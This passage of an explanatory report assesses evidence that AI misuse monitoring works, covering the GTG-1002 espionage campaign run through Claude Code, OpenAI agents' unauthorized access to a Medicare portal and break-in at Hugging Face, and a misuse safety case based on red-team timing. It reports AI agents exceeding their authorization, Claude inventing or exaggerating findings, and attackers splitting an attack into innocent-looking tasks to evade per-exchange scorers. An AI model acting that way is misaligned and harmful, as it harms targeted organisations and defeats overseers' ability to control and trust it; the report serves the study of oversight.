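| --- | --- | --- |
| Sent by users | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded by the proxy | about 99 | about 99 |
| Flagged by the scorer | about 89 | about 89 |
| Read by a reviewer | about 17 | about 89 |
| Judged harmful | about 13 | about 71 |

The scorer's recall alone would suggest that both systems catch 90% of the harm. Real results probably differ somewhat from these figures, because the stages don't fail independently. A harmful exchange that the scorer misses may also look innocent to a reviewer.

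An operator could measure the whole chain by having trusted testers send known harmful requests through ordinary accounts. If 60 of 100 requests led to the right decision, the system's estimated success rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Unlike exchanges inserted into the review queue, these requests would also test the proxy, the scorer and the escalation rules. However, they would cover only the kinds of abuse that the testers thought of.

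Measuring a reduction in actual harm is much harder. Suppose 20% of abusers reach their goal under an old monitoring system and 10% under a new one. A trial that randomly assigned accounts to the two systems would need about 200 abusers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an abuser, that means about 4 million accounts. No trial could be large enough to measure the effect on very rare disasters. The operator would also have to find out whether each abuser succeeded, but it usually can't see the fraud or break-in happen.

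The table lists the main kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count of bans or reports | the operator acts on some cases | the count rises with more abuse, better detection or stricter rules |
| Account of a real case | the system can catch or miss a case of this kind | nobody knows how typical the case is |
| Replay of a past incident | a new monitor would have raised an alarm | the designers already know what to look for |
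| Planted cases | the share caught by the whole chain | real abusers may behave differently |
| Controlled comparison | how much harm the system prevents | it needs many abusers and information about what they did |

### Providers' reports of misuse

Anthropic regularly publishes accounts of misuse it has detected. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers a single operation in detail, and *Countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers many more. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware and hacking groups, tags the 2026 report with 37 of the code numbers Anthropic gives to the actors it tracks.

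Anthropic's list of 37 groups is good evidence that monitoring repeatedly finds real misuse. But readers can't tell from it what share of such groups Anthropic found, because it could have published the same list whether it had missed 5 others or 5,000. The same applies to the successes described earlier, such as Anthropic's discovery of a spam network and OpenAI's report to the FBI. Providers can report only the cases they know of, and they choose which of those to publish.

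### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group used the coding agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

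The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and divided the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. A scorer that judged each exchange separately would therefore have had little evidence of an attack. Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection", which suggests that the pattern across many requests exposed the group. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Anthropic doesn't specify which signal led to the detection, or whether software or an employee detected the attack first.

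The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data.

By then the group had broken into a handful of the targets. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term use. Banning the group's accounts didn't remove it from the victims' networks. The victims had to do that themselves, so notifying them may have mattered as much as the bans.

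Monitoring would have to be very fast to prevent such break-ins. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and in another it took two to six hours to collect and sort the contents of a database. A team that reviewed each day's flags the next morning would see them after both tasks were finished.

The low number of successful break-ins doesn't measure how well the monitoring worked, because there is no comparison from which to estimate how many break-ins the bans prevented. Some of the roughly 30 organisations would have kept the attackers out anyway. Claude also hindered the operation by exaggerating its findings and sometimes inventing them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work.

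Outsiders also can't check several parts of the account. Anthropic doesn't state when the campaign began, so the time it took to detect is unknown. It doesn't name the victims, say how many accounts it banned, or list technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other companies could search for in their own records. Anthropic estimated Claude's share of the work from its own logs. Those logs cover only Claude, so they wouldn't show whether the group used other companies' models or switched to one after the bans.

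Anthropic responded by improving its classifiers for cyberattacks and prototyping systems for earlier detection. It hasn't published how much sooner these changes would have caught GTG-1002. The case is fairly strong evidence that monitoring can catch an attack made up of innocent-looking requests, but it doesn't show how often it does.

### The Medicare portal

Two incidents in 2026 show how long detection can take. Both involved agents that OpenAI was running internally for training and evaluation, so they are weak evidence about how well it monitors customers' traffic. They do test whether a company can recognise a serious problem in its own records and act on it.

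In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June (still 18 June in UTC) | the agent accesses the portal |
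| by 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | the agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | the agency confirms the weakness in its system |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the access and at least another 29 to report it. It emailed the report to an address for tips from the public, where it went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

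IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the model was experimental and ran without the full set of safeguards used in its public products. OpenAI found the incident in a review of earlier activity that it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Information Age reports that the review covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI therefore already had records of the access, but only a later incident prompted it to search them.

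The agency that ran the portal didn't notice the access either, so an operator can't count on the target to report such access. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had failed to detect the access.

OpenAI's description of what the agent had obtained also changed. In its email of 10 September, the company said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. In the later statement quoted by IT-Online, it still ruled out access to individual patient records but said the material the agent had retrieved included credentials. The first reading of even complete logs can be wrong, so an operator should label early findings as provisional.

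In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its handling of the incident. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). A better detector would have shortened the first delay but not the second, which only a different rule about when to notify people could have reduced.

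### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of the agents' cybersecurity skills. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27 June | a monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
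| 5 July | a second alert leads staff to take an affected internal service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11 to 13 July | the agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19 July | a third alert leads to a new investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and stops the tests |

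The first alert came two weeks before the attack, and staff correctly traced it to the cybersecurity test. As in the Tumbler Ridge case, people with the power to act had a warning and decided it didn't justify the stronger measure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, but says this is clear only in hindsight. It also says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand how significant the agents' actions were.

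OpenAI connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had announced it. Even the alert of 19 July didn't point to Hugging Face at first. OpenAI made the link after it found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and the two companies compared what they knew.

Coverage was also a problem. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning that some of its models write out as they work, but mainly when employees used coding agents rather than in research runs like this test. It now aims to cover all runs in which a model can use tools.

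The company also changed what staff should do after an alert. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff who receive a page can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity, whereas on 27 June the default was to let the test continue.

### Replays, reviews and a faster warning

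OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Replay tests like this are useful because a monitor that failed on a known incident would clearly be inadequate, but passing one is easier than catching something new. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight helped it get better at finding this type of behaviour in old runs.

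The claim also covers only the alert. A page more than a day ahead would have helped only if someone had then stopped the test, and the alert of 27 June came much earlier. OpenAI also doesn't report how often the new system raises false alarms. If a company checked 1,000,000 runs a day and the monitor wrongly paged staff about 0.01% of them, staff would receive 100 false pages a day. Checking these would take 50 hours a day at 30 minutes each, and tired staff might start to dismiss them.

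OpenAI makes a similar claim about the safeguards in its public products. It says its filters would have flagged the agents' work in this test as unsafe. It also says that in preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The company had switched such safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. These results also come from an incident that OpenAI already understood.

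The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that OpenAI has added real-time monitoring of models in training. With the new measures, OpenAI alerted the New South Wales government to a later incident within 48 hours, compared with 83 days in the Medicare case. But this is a single incident reported by the company itself, and OpenAI had also promised to notify affected organisations immediately, so the faster alert may be due as much to that policy as to the monitoring.

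Anthropic responded to the Hugging Face attack by reviewing hundreds of millions of its own transcripts. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that it had found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. The news report doesn't give the review's recall, so it is hard to know how reassuring this is. If there had been two breaches and the review had a 50% chance of catching each, it would have had a 25% chance of missing both.

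OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings about the Hugging Face incident. It also asked the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis, which runs to 91 pages. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes all three alerts and the decisions that followed. Their analysis therefore provides independent evidence about how the agents behaved during the attack, but not about how well OpenAI's monitoring and escalation worked.

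### A safety case for misuse safeguards

If nobody can run a trial large enough to measure harm directly, an operator can try to estimate the harm from things it can test. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how this might work. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one in the paper concerns a hypothetical company's AI assistant and a "novice" who wants to cause large-scale harm but has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The argument has to show that the assistant adds less than a chosen amount of expected damage.

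The central idea is that safeguards work by slowing abusers down. The company first asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the company records how long each member takes.

The calculation also counts bans as lost time. In the main test, the company tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time, because actual bans would interrupt the work. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite identity checks. If getting each request answered takes 0.3 days and every tenth request leads to a ban that adds 2 days, the average is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 days per request.

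The next step converts time into risk:

risk = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of people who make a serious attempt each year, *D* is the damage if one succeeds, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who invests time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to invest. The integral is the average chance of success.

Safeguards change *p*. Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant makes two requests a day, so each takes half a day. If getting past the safeguards adds half a day per request, the work takes twice as long, and 60 days of effort achieve only what 30 days would have achieved before. The table applies this to an invented case with ten attempts a year, where each success does $100 million of damage. Eight people give up after 60 days and two after 200.

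| Situation | Chance of success after 60 days | Chance of success after 200 days | Expected successes a year | Expected damage a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No assistant | 1% | 4% | 0.16 | $16 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 5% | 20% | 0.80 | $80 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 2% | 10% | 0.36 | $36 million |

Compared with having no assistant, releasing the assistant adds $20 million a year in expected damage with safeguards and $64 million without them. If the company had set its limit at $25 million, it could release the assistant only with safeguards.

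### Response time in the safety case

Safeguards can also fail after release, for example when someone publishes a jailbreak that works on every request. The red team therefore keeps testing, and the company promises to fix the problem or restrict access within a month of learning that the risk is on track to exceed the limit.

Clymer and colleagues tested whether a month is fast enough by simulating a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. Novices already partway through an attempt then progressed faster, but still needed time to finish. In the example, the risk took three months to reach the limit, so a company that acted within one month would stay below it.

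The month begins when the company identifies the problem, so early detection is essential. In the Medicare case, discovery alone took up to 54 days. That incident involved an agent's unauthorised actions rather than a user's misuse, and a dedicated red team might well notice a public jailbreak sooner. But a company using this argument would need evidence of how quickly it detects failures, as well as a promise about how quickly it fixes them.

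### Which inputs are measured and which are guesses

The estimate includes all the elements of good evidence in some form: a number of attempts, a comparison with having no assistant, and an outcome measured in damage. But only some of the numbers come from tests.

| Input | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | red-team tests |
| Time lost to a ban | a separate test, adjusted by experts for illegal ways of getting an account |
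| Chance of success with an unprotected assistant | experts' judgement, based on tests of the model's abilities |
| Chance of success without an assistant | experts' judgement |
| Number of attempts, time people invest, and damage | experts' judgement |
| Response time | the company's own plan; Clymer and colleagues call their figure of one month "arbitrary" |

The guesses can easily determine the result. In the invented example, if 15 people a year made an attempt instead of 10, with the same mix of persistence, the protected assistant would add $30 million of expected damage and exceed the limit. Red-teaming could not reveal the mistake, because red-teamers measure how hard an attempt is, not how many people will make one.

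The model also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. The hypothetical company reports the worst cases to the police, but the formula doesn't account for reports that lead to an arrest and end an attempt, which may make the estimate too pessimistic. Reviewers' mistakes affect the estimate only if they change how often the company bans abusers, and the model omits the harm that wrongful bans do to innocent users.

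Clymer and colleagues acknowledge these limits, describing the whole as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They write that some of the model's assumptions are false but that a company can compensate by choosing cautious values. However, a company that keeps overestimating the danger will restrict useful products and may stop taking the estimates seriously. The researchers still think an uncertain model is generally better than none. That seems right if the company publishes results for a range of guesses, because outsiders can then see which guesses matter most, whereas a single figure would make the estimate look far more certain than it is.

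The method suits harms that take a novice weeks or months of work, because the company has time to notice a failure and respond. It is poorly suited to experienced groups that can break into a network within hours, as in the GTG-1002 campaign. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving threats as an open question.
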